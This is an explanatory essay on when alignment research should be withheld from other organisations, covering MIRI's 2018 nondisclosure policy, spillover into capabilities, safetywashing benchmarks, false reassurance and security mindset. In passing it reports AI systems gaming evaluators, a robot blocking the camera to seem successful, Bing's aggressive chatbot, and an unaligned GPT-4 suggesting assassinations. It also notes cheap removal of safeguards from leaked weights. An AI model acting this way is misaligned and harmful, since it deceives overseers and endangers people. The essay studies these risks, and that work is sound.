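# When to withhold alignment research from other organisations

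## The decision and where the conditions come from

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems become very capable. Computer scientists habitually publish their results, and alignment researchers have mostly done the same. But some alignment researchers think certain results should be shared with only some organisations, or with nobody, because an idea that helps a careful developer make AI safer may also help a careless one build a more powerful system sooner.

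The decision arises when one group has a useful result that another organisation wants. Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to tell, from the inner workings of a neural network, whether the network is pursuing the goal its developers intended. A company that trains large models asks for the method. The laboratory (the holder) can publish everything, give the method to this company (the recipient) under an agreement, give it to several companies, publish only the evidence that the method works, or tell no one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four similar levels of disclosure and compares them with the practice of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

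Competing AI companies now face versions of this choice. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Later that month, six US companies signed a White House accord under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) suggests that this clause could be the most important in the accord, because competition law might otherwise hinder such talks. Each company will still decide what to share at the meetings.

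### Why a safety result can be risky to share

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever it is used for, and capabilities research makes systems stronger or cheaper. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple picture of AI research from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) In this picture, general AI research moves the "capability frontier", the most that current systems can do. Safety research widens the "safety range", the span of capability that developers can handle without disaster. If safety research never moved the frontier, an organisation would have no safety reason to withhold an alignment result, because sharing it could only widen the safety range.

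An alignment result can also be used to make AI systems more capable. This is called spillover, and it is a form of information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Epistemic Norms* applies the term "information hazard" to material that could help people misuse AI. The worry about alignment research is wider, because a developer with no bad intentions may use a result to build a system it cannot control.

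In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, offered two analogies for the overlap. The first is interval arithmetic, a way of computing with error bounds. An ordinary square-root program takes one number and returns one number. The interval version takes a lower and an upper bound, say 3.9 and 4.1, and returns bounds on the answer, here about 1.97 and 2.03. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about rounding errors and doesn't speed anything up. The user learns only how wrong the answer can be. If alignment insights are like that, Soares argued, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

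He gives probability theory as a contrary case. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, even though nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. An alignment insight of this sort might look harmless when published and contribute to stronger systems years later.

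Soares did not claim to know which analogy fits. He thought it very hard to predict what a given insight will unlock, and concluded that MIRI should be slow to release things, perhaps very slow. But he conceded that if existing deep learning is already close to AGI, a new theoretical idea has little time to influence capabilities, and most of its effect would come from direct use in making those systems safe. This argument for keeping theory secret therefore gets weaker the sooner one expects AGI. It does not weaken in the same way for techniques for training today's networks, which a competitor could use almost immediately.

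Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the two kinds of work could not be separated cleanly but could perhaps be separated enough. She was commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), which describes what a trustworthy AGI project would need. She suggested assuming that algorithms with certain properties exist, then asking how to build an aligned system from them. A researcher working this way does not have to invent the powerful algorithms first. It is less clear whether the answers would apply to deep learning, a doubt Kosoy raised herself.

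### MIRI's policy of November 2018

In its annual appeal to donors in December 2017, MIRI (2017) still described its aim as sharing new insights and techniques with leading or up-and-coming developers. Eleven months later, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

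Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first such organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences. MIRI's review of 2018 still lists many papers and posts, although the unpublished share was larger than Scott Garrabrant, who led one of its research programmes, had expected.

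The policy was meant to protect a kind of research that MIRI calls deconfusion. Soares defined it loosely as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity will ask what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, and Soares says the best mathematicians of 1700 were hardly less confused. Later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts that students can now simply learn. His other example is electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell then turned those notes into a few lines of mathematics.

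Soares believed that alignment was still at the notebook stage. He admitted that he could not easily explain what "optimization" means or what it means to "aim" a powerful system at a task. MIRI's earlier work included logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Machine-learning engineers had no use for this theory, and MIRI had not intended it for them. The newer work went further into software and included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn. MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost, but a method as general as gradient descent and easier to understand would interest anybody who builds AI. The fear of spillover is therefore more plausible for this work than for logical induction.

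Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster.
- Half-confused ideas would be of little use to a wider set of people, as Faraday's journals were less useful than Maxwell's equations.
- Researchers would reach the critical insights faster if they did not stop to write expositions or feel pressure to justify their intuitions to outsiders.
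- Deconfusion might lead to advances in capabilities, and researchers could think more freely when they did not have to worry about that.
- Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before releasing an idea widely than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Only the last two have to do with danger, and even they are partly about getting research done. Soares reported that researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not thought through. When MIRI set up closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave, people said that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming ranged wider. This is evidence of a kind, but it consists of self-reports from people inside the experiment, and Soares gave no comparison of what they produced with and without the closed doors. (He was candid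 about the status of the whole passage: he wanted to convey what he believed, and was not offering an argument that should persuade any rational reader.)

This list applies only partly to a group with a finished, tested technique, because its result is already useful to others and takes only a few weeks to write up. The burden of proof does carry over. Soares described many alignment-related insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", which means that whoever wants to publish has to justify it. MIRI expected this approach to make it harder to recruit, get outside feedback and raise funds.

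### The exception and its three conditions

Soares was not keen to press MIRI's unfinished ideas on anyone until they were much clearer, but in a bracketed aside he made an exception for a certain kind of project that came asking. It would have "a commitment to the common good", a "large professed interest" in deconfusion, and "an adequate security mindset", which is the habit of asking how a system could fail and removing the assumptions on which its safety rests.

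The commitment to the common good concerns the recipient's aims. A skilled and careful developer can still intend to use powerful AI only for the benefit of its owners or its state, in which case better alignment makes the AI more obedient to the wrong people. Security mindset concerns whether the recipient can pursue its aims safely. A well-meaning laboratory without it may mistake a partial result for a full solution and go ahead with a system it would otherwise have held back. The interest in deconfusion concerns whether the recipient can use the result, since rough notes are useful only to a reader willing to work through them. This last condition is specific to MIRI's kind of research. An organisation with a different kind of result would instead require the skill and will to apply that result.

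The aside comes in a passage on why early deconfusion work is of little use to most people, so it is poorly suited to be a safety rule for releasing dangerous results. But elsewhere in the post, Soares listed the audiences MIRI might later choose from for each finding: the general public, other closed safety groups, and groups with a strong commitment to security mindset and the common good. The description of the last audience omits the interest in deconfusion but keeps the other two conditions.

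MIRI gave no test for any of the three conditions. Soares did not explain what a recipient would have to show, who would judge it, or how much security mindset is "adequate". Replying in a comment under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* (2018), MIRI conceded that "a commitment to the common good" was among its most opaque criteria. It said the phrase meant caring about people alive today and about the long-term future, and having enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good.

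MIRI had drawn up those criteria before the secrecy policy and for another purpose. In its 2017 appeal, MIRI described the kind of project it thought could safely be the first to build AGI. Such a project would have the commitment to the common good and the security mindset, along with tight security, trustworthy leadership, ample resources, the ability to keep its research closed and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

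### The nearest thing to a test

MIRI promised to say more about the criteria. Its fullest published account is *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, the document Kosoy was commenting on. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote it in November 2017 as an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked what a "good project" would look like. It stayed private until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the post's LessWrong discussion that staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with, and eventually released the draft almost unchanged, with reminders of its date throughout.

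| Dimension | What the project needs |
| --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Reliable people in legal and practical control of the AI system and the research behind it |
| Research closure | The ability to keep research inside a trusted group instead of releasing it by default |
| Strong operational security | Protection that stops outsiders, intelligence agencies included, from taking the code or enough information to recreate it within about a year |
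| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff with a credible commitment to people's welfare now and to a good long-term future |
| Alignment mindset | Someone with technical control who can invent deep new safety measures, and a staff who all expect alignment to be very hard and very dangerous |
| Requisite resources | Enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight for a lead of a year or more over less cautious rivals |

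Yudkowsky graded each dimension as "token", "improving" or "adequate". Command, operational security and resources also have an "excellent" level, and resources has a fifth, "unrealistic". On the resources scale, a token project has enough money and good researchers to attract more of both. An improving project can achieve an unusual goal at least a year ahead of the field, and an adequate one has a two-year lead on everyone. An excellent project is the single one that much of the research community regards as the one to join. The unrealistic level is a global Manhattan Project with no rivals and a decade or more to spare, which he advised against attempting. He said he tends to see only two grades, adequate and not adequate, and had supplied the others because the researcher asked.

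This is one author's view of projects that would build AGI, so a holder has to adapt it when deciding whether to share a result. Command, closure and operational security directly affect whether the result will stay with the recipient, though Soares's aside named none of them. Resources are harder to adapt, because Yudkowsky counted them in a project's favour to help a careful project stay ahead, but a rich recipient that fails on the other dimensions is also best able to turn an alignment result into a stronger system.

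One of his remarks applies easily here. He argued that if a project with adequate closure joins one whose closure is only improving, the combined project has only improving closure, and that the same goes for the other dimensions. Similarly, if a holder that guards its work well passes a result to a laxer recipient, that result is then roughly only as secure as the recipient keeps it.

Yudkowsky's thresholds for closure and operational security translate less well, because he set them for a particular scenario. In that scenario, a project spends at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough to prevent others from building a dangerous one, and anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. He guessed that leaked ideas, even without the code, might let someone else build a catastrophic system with a tenth of the labour, but he did not explain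 the figure. Few alignment results could do that much harm, and a holder that demanded his level of protection for every result would share almost nothing. How much to ask of a recipient depends on how much harm the result could do.

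## Sorting a result by the harm it could do elsewhere

An alignment result can do harm in four ways if another organisation has it. It can help that organisation build a more capable system, which is called spillover. It can lead the organisation to deploy a system it should have held back. It can make a system obey someone who means harm. And it can speed up a race between developers who respond to extra safety by going faster.

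In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe similar problems for governments and foundations that fund alignment work. They rank the problems roughly by how much harm they expect, with spillover first and obedience to a bad master last, but don't defend the ranking. They also think funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to remain very beneficial overall.

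### Spillover

Nate Soares's 2018 analogies, interval arithmetic and probability theory, mark the ends of a range, and an organisation can ask which one its own result more closely resembles. If the result only describes a system, as the error bounds of interval arithmetic do, it gives a recipient little help in building a stronger one. If it explains why learning works at all, it is closer to probability theory, and Soares's worry about slow, unpredictable spillover applies.

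Many results fit neither analogy. A new training method may improve products within months, so it has a direct and near-term effect on capabilities. Alignment researchers have argued about this most over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Developers can use it both to improve a model's summaries and to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

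In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought researchers would struggle with harder alignment problems until they had built the basic solution and seen where it failed. RLHF's techniques also carry over to more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. On capabilities, he argued that imitation learning, where a model copies good human answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

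In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The critic believed that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano gave other reasons for its success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had already become.

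Christiano and the critic then estimated how much ChatGPT might have sped up AGI. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought that an increase of this size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks for ChatGPT, partly because the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and also worried that ChatGPT had brought more large companies into the race.

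The evidence was messy. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences between them. Other commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed the underlying data as well, so the comparison does not isolate RLHF. The critic later cited Microsoft's aggressive Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as an example of the unsellable product a company gets without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another commenter's guess, and a third participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

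Another commenter argued that the safety researchers who developed RLHF achieved nothing if companies would have used it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. That seems right, but a holder that takes credit for bringing a safety benefit forward must also count the capabilities it brought forward as a harm.

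Nobody in this exchange had a controlled comparison, so the size of the spillover remains a guess. The critic's underlying question, whether the result removes an obstacle that keeps a product off the market, is more useful to whoever holds the result than either estimate. A method that makes an erratic model dependable enough to sell is worth money to every developer, whatever its inventors intended.

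### When interpretability succeeds

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could show that a model is deceiving its developers even when its answers look fine. It can also teach developers how to build better networks. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on models that can take in longer texts. According to the paper, the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research.

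Some alignment researchers conclude that interpretability becomes dangerous when it succeeds. Findings that explain only small parts of a network are of little use to a developer. Once researchers can explain what each part does, a developer can see which parts limit performance and redesign them. An AI system that could analyse its own workings might redesign itself in the same way. A broader version of the argument holds that any reliable way to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability, so almost all effective alignment research also advances capabilities.

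Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights of this kind add much, because so many people are already trying to raise capabilities on purpose. Researchers who favour openness add that the field has plenty of ideas but lacks knowledge of which ones work. Most ideas fail, and everyone is busy with their own, so a clever suggestion in an alignment paper will usually have little effect. This objection is more reassuring for a holder with an untested idea than for one with a tested method, since a convincing experiment shows others that the idea works.

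If an interpretability method becomes more dangerous as it works better, the organisation holding it cannot classify it just once. A technique that was safe to publish when it worked on toy networks may be worth reassessing when it works on the largest models.

### What safety benchmarks reveal about spillover

A holder who wants to measure spillover can come closest with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

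They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. They collected the models' results on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation between models.

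Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings, treating anything below 0.4 as low. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
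| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of a kind that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −0.50 |
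| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability, and that verbal arguments were poor predictors of which ones would. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents capability gains as safety progress, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

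Their clearest example is calibration. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70 percent confident is right about 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

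Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The term containing *c* measures calibration, and the rest depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model always claims 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another always claims 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better. So a developer can improve this "safety" score just by training a more accurate model. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that uses only the calibration term.

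These correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on many safety tests. They don't directly measure spillover, which is the effect of a safety technique on capability. They do imply that a holder can't tell from a gain on a benchmark like TruthfulQA whether it has found an alignment result or a capabilities result. A better check is to compare one model's safety and capability scores before and after applying the technique. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to stop making this kind of comparison once a benchmark becomes popular, but a holder can still make it when examining its own work. The check will catch a direct boost to capability, but not an idea that somebody else later develops into one.

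The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and studies from 2026 complicate its findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that supposedly test the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, a single underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation, and three separate abilities explained 77 percent.

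*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the scoring rule also matters in tests of AI agents. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. When the team averaged a model's success on safe and unsafe records, the result had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. When they counted only how many safe records the model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16 across 20 models, but it had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine. The team calls its analysis exploratory, and a holder should be wary of releasing or withholding anything on the strength of one published correlation.

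### False reassurance

A partial fix can do harm without making any system more capable, because it may lead a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. The developer may misjudge the remaining risk, or may judge it correctly and deploy anyway because somebody else will bear most of it.

Guest and colleagues illustrate the misjudgement with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it had succeeded. A developer that relied on the evaluators' approval would have counted this as progress. A recipient with a security mindset is more likely to ask how the training could make a system look successful when it isn't.

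Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley problem" for the case where the developer knows the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 units from deploying a system and loses 100 if the system causes a catastrophe. It will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Society as a whole gains 20 units from deployment and loses 2,000 in a catastrophe, so deployment is good for society only if the chance is below 1 percent.

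| Chance of catastrophe | What the developer does | Expected result for society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent | Holds the system back | 0 |
| 5 percent | Deploys | −80 |
| 0.5 percent | Deploys | +10 |

An alignment technique that cuts the risk from 30 percent to 5 percent leaves society worse off because the developer now deploys a system it would otherwise have held back. A further improvement would fix this, but the developer has no selfish reason to wait. This valley is the range of risk between the developer's threshold and society's, and it is wider when the developer would bear less of the harm. The same problem can arise before deployment, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even inside the laboratory.

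Security mindset does not solve this problem, because the developer already understands the risk. The recipient has to care about people outside the company, or answer to someone who does. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a deployment.

They apply the worry about reassurance to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but they think the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not. The chatbot's behaviour made many more people aware of alignment problems and did little damage. RLHF would have hidden the symptoms, and it might not work on more capable systems.

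Christiano rejects this kind of argument. If developers run into a problem that RLHF can fix, he expects them to use RLHF or some cruder patch eventually, so withholding RLHF will not force them to look for a deeper solution. Researchers who want to study the failures can still train models without RLHF. I think this is persuasive for patches that are easy to find, but less so for a fix that would take a developer years to discover, because withholding it might keep a dangerous system off the market for that long.

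### The wrong master

If alignment means that a system does what its developer intends, it also helps developers with bad intentions. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where a principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf another acts. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses AI to conduct mass surveillance and entrench its power. Alignment makes the AI more useful to that government. It also removes a deterrent, because a government that fears the AI will cause a catastrophic accident has a reason not to rely on it.

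Alignment with a well-meaning developer helps prevent misuse by customers. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, it trained a version only to be as helpful as possible. A tester who played an anti-AI radical reported that this version suggested assassinating leaders in the field, naming them and giving reasons. OpenAI then used another round of RLHF to make the model less harmful. The same method produced both kinds of behaviour, depending on what the company rewarded. An organisation that shares a training method therefore can't control what the recipient uses it to reward, unless it can set enforceable terms.

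The recipient's good intentions also won't stop others from misusing its model if it leaks. In 2023, people with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could largely remove the developer's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

A holder that believes it has solved a large part of the alignment problem has reason to worry about malicious developers, since sharing the solution would give them the control over an AGI that they now lack. Some people see little point in this worry. They argue that nobody knows how to control an AGI, so if one appeared today everyone would die regardless of who built it. Ren and colleagues include this argument in a list of those they consider dubious. It depends on alignment remaining unsolved, so at most it may reassure a holder that has a small improvement to share.

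Withholding can also do harm here. If a malicious recipient is going to build a powerful system anyway, withholding the result makes the system less likely to serve the recipient well and more likely to cause an accident that could hurt everybody. So how likely the recipient is to build the system without help matters more than how bad its aims are.

### Faster racing

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one has better protection. A developer could respond to an alignment result in this way by releasing systems faster. Suppose it accepts a 2 percent chance of disaster for each new system and needs a year of testing to get the risk that low. Then it receives a technique that cuts the testing to six months. It could keep its yearly schedule and use the extra six months to reduce the risk further. But if a rival is close behind, the developer may instead release two systems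 a year, each with a 2 percent risk. The risk per system would stay the same, but the risk per year would nearly double, and everyone else would have less time to prepare for each system.

In a race, a recipient may want to go slowly but feel unable to. This differs from the dangerous valley, which can trap a developer that has no competitors.

Alignment work can also intensify a race by bringing in money and attention. Guest and colleagues point out that more useful systems earn more, and that developers can invest the earnings in the next, larger system. They mention reports that Google's parent company declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. Even warnings can have this effect, because an argument that AI could be catastrophic usually implies that it could be extremely powerful. Concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all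 of which later advanced capabilities.

Christiano gives a reason to doubt that holding back would help. If developers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer, and investment will rise more abruptly when they notice their mistake. He would much rather training a transformative system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to increase suddenly. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so delay in the early years is less useful than it seems.

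The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. Guest and colleagues mention risk compensation only in a footnote, as a label for one part of the dangerous valley, and don't measure it. ChatGPT did provoke competitors, but it was a whole product with a convenient interface, so it is weak evidence of what happens when one laboratory quietly gives another a safety technique. If developers are already going as fast as their money and computing power allow, one more result may not change their pace. A holder should take racing most seriously when lack of safety is what is slowing the recipient down.

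### Matching results to recipients

The routes suggest different checks for different kinds of result. Nobody has measured how often each kind does harm, so the entries below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Kind of result | Likely routes to harm | What matters most in the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A warning about a failure, such as a demonstration that some training method produces deceptive models | Little spillover; it may draw attention to how powerful AI could become | Very little, and even a careless developer may be worth warning |
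| An evaluation that tests for a dangerous property | False reassurance when a model passes; spillover if the test mostly rewards capability | Security mindset |
| A safeguard against misuse by customers | False reassurance; earlier release | Security mindset, and a common good commitment if the safeguard is only partial |
| A training method that makes systems do what the developer wants | Spillover within months; the wrong master; racing | Common good commitment |
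| A method for reading a network's inner workings | Spillover that grows as the method improves; false reassurance if it misses something | Security mindset and closure |
| A theory of how minds or optimisers work | Spillover that may take years and that nobody can predict | Closure and operational security |

A result can move from one row to another after the holder has shared it. For example, a test for honesty becomes a training method once a developer rewards a model for passing it. The model may become more honest, or it may only learn to pass the test, in which case the developer can no longer use the test to measure honesty. Before sharing an evaluation, a holder should therefore ask whether the recipient will keep it out of training.

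## What security mindset requires of AI safety work

A holder that asks for security mindset in a recipient first has to decide what the phrase means. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Bruce Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how things "can be made to fail". One of his examples is a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted a tube of live ants to it. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

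He thought this outlook was harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he admired a course at the University of Washington that was trying to teach it. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would have been pleased, but she worked out how a thief could steal a car that way.

Some readers thought Schneier was unfair to engineers. One replied under his essay that good engineering also requires thinking about failures. Another made a similar point under CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a Princeton University blog post about the essay. This reader said that anyone who works with many processes running at once knows that, over a few billion events, chance causes failures that are harder to foresee than a human adversary's attacks. The correction is fair, and it means that an AI laboratory could acquire the habit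 of thinking about failures without hiring anyone from computer security.

### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, divides the skill in two. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. The deeper skill is protecting a system against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Yudkowsky presented this division as his own addition to Schneier's idea. He warned that people with only the first, easier skill tend to overestimate how safe they are.

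He explains the difference with a file of passwords. A computer has to check what users type when they log in, and the simplest way is to keep a list of everybody's password. An attacker who reads the list can log in as anyone, so the programmer tries to protect it:

1. The programmer hides the file in a special part of the disk. But the code that guards this part runs less often than other code, so it may contain more bugs, and there may be a way to read the disk without going through it at all.
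2. The programmer encrypts the file. The computer must still decrypt it to check a password, so the key has to be somewhere on the machine, where an attacker may find it too.
3. The programmer hides the key in another special place, then encrypts the key and hides the key to that. Seven keys aren't much better than two, because an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.
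4. The programmer stops storing passwords. The computer puts each one through a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, and keeps only the output. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the outputs.

An attacker who steals the list of hashes can't log in by typing them, because the computer would hash them again. The system's security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody reads the file. Hiding and encrypting the file had kept that assumption and made it more complicated.

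Yudkowsky would still hide the list of hashes, in case someone finds a way to break the hash. But he wants one main defence that should hold by itself, with the others in reserve. He says an intern at the US National Security Agency would need only an afternoon to break a message that an amateur had run through twenty home-made codes, though the amateur may feel sure that somebody could break a few of the codes but not all of them.

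In the discussion under *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a former security consultant pointed out that the textbook answer, hashing passwords, removes one assumption but keeps several others. The user still sends the actual password to the website at every login, so an attacker can get it with a fake login page or from a leak in the server's memory. Cryptographers know how to let users prove they know a password without sending it, but the consultant could find nobody using a proper version.

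Another commenter, who had recently taken a computer security class, doubted that there were two distinct skills. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, but one might expect two peaks if some people had the talent and others lacked it. The commenter also recognised several of Yudkowsky's ideas as standard principles from the class, such as "default deny" (forbid whatever nobody has explicitly allowed) and "least privilege" (give each part of a system only the access it needs). In the commenter's view, most software is insecure because companies lack even ordinary paranoia and don't promote people for preventing attacks. If this is right, a laboratory can learn much of the standard from a textbook, and its incentives may matter more than the talent of its staff.

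### Why a search finds rare failures

Security professionals worry about very unlikely failures because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, in each session. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Say that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input then hits one of these with a probability of

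10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

At a billion inputs per second, the first misbehaviour would appear after about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

A search can be far faster if the program gives any sign that a guess is getting closer. Suppose it takes slightly longer to respond for each additional correct byte of a dangerous input. An attacker can then try all 256 possible values for the first byte, keep the right one and move on to the next. For 1,000 bytes this takes at most 256,000 tries, or about a quarter of a millisecond at the same speed. Real attacks are messier, but they exploit hints in much the same way.

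A commenter on CITP's post gave the example of document formats that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string. The chance that the same string appears inside the attachment is negligible, so a programmer may reasonably not check for it. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier and the time of day, someone who knows both can predict it and plant it in a file. The chance of a match may then be 1 in 100 or higher.

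Yudkowsky argues that the trouble comes from optimisation, whether or not there is an adversary. By optimisation he means any process, even a mindless one, that systematically selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states that nobody planned for. Training a neural network is one such process, because it searches through an enormous number of possible networks for one that scores well. The robot that put its hand between the camera and the object could do this without wanting to deceive anyone, because training had selected a behaviour that scored well. A capable AI system also searches for ways to complete a task, and may find actions its developers never considered.

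### Six requirements

Yudkowsky doubted that a handful of platitudes could give anyone security mindset, and his dialogue contains no checklist. But his examples imply that an AI developer should:

- write down the argument that its system is safe;
- state the assumptions as neutral facts, without words like "works", "fails" or "enough";
- check whether there is good reason to believe each one;
- treat an unexpected event as proof that some belief was false, even if the event did no harm;
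- prefer designs that stay safe whatever the value of an unknown quantity turns out to be;
- let the system do only what someone has approved, instead of listing what it may not do.

Yudkowsky is looking for neutral facts, such as that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. It is easy to fall short of this. "Nobody can guess the password" only asserts that the attacker will fail, and "the password is too hard to guess" depends on what the designer wants. Fifty bits of entropy means about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, equally likely possibilities, so a trillion guesses give the attacker roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of success. The limit on guesses can be broken down further. The total stays below about 800 billion if the system makes the attacker wait a second between attempts on each connection, there are fewer than 300,000 connections,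 and the attack lasts less than a month.

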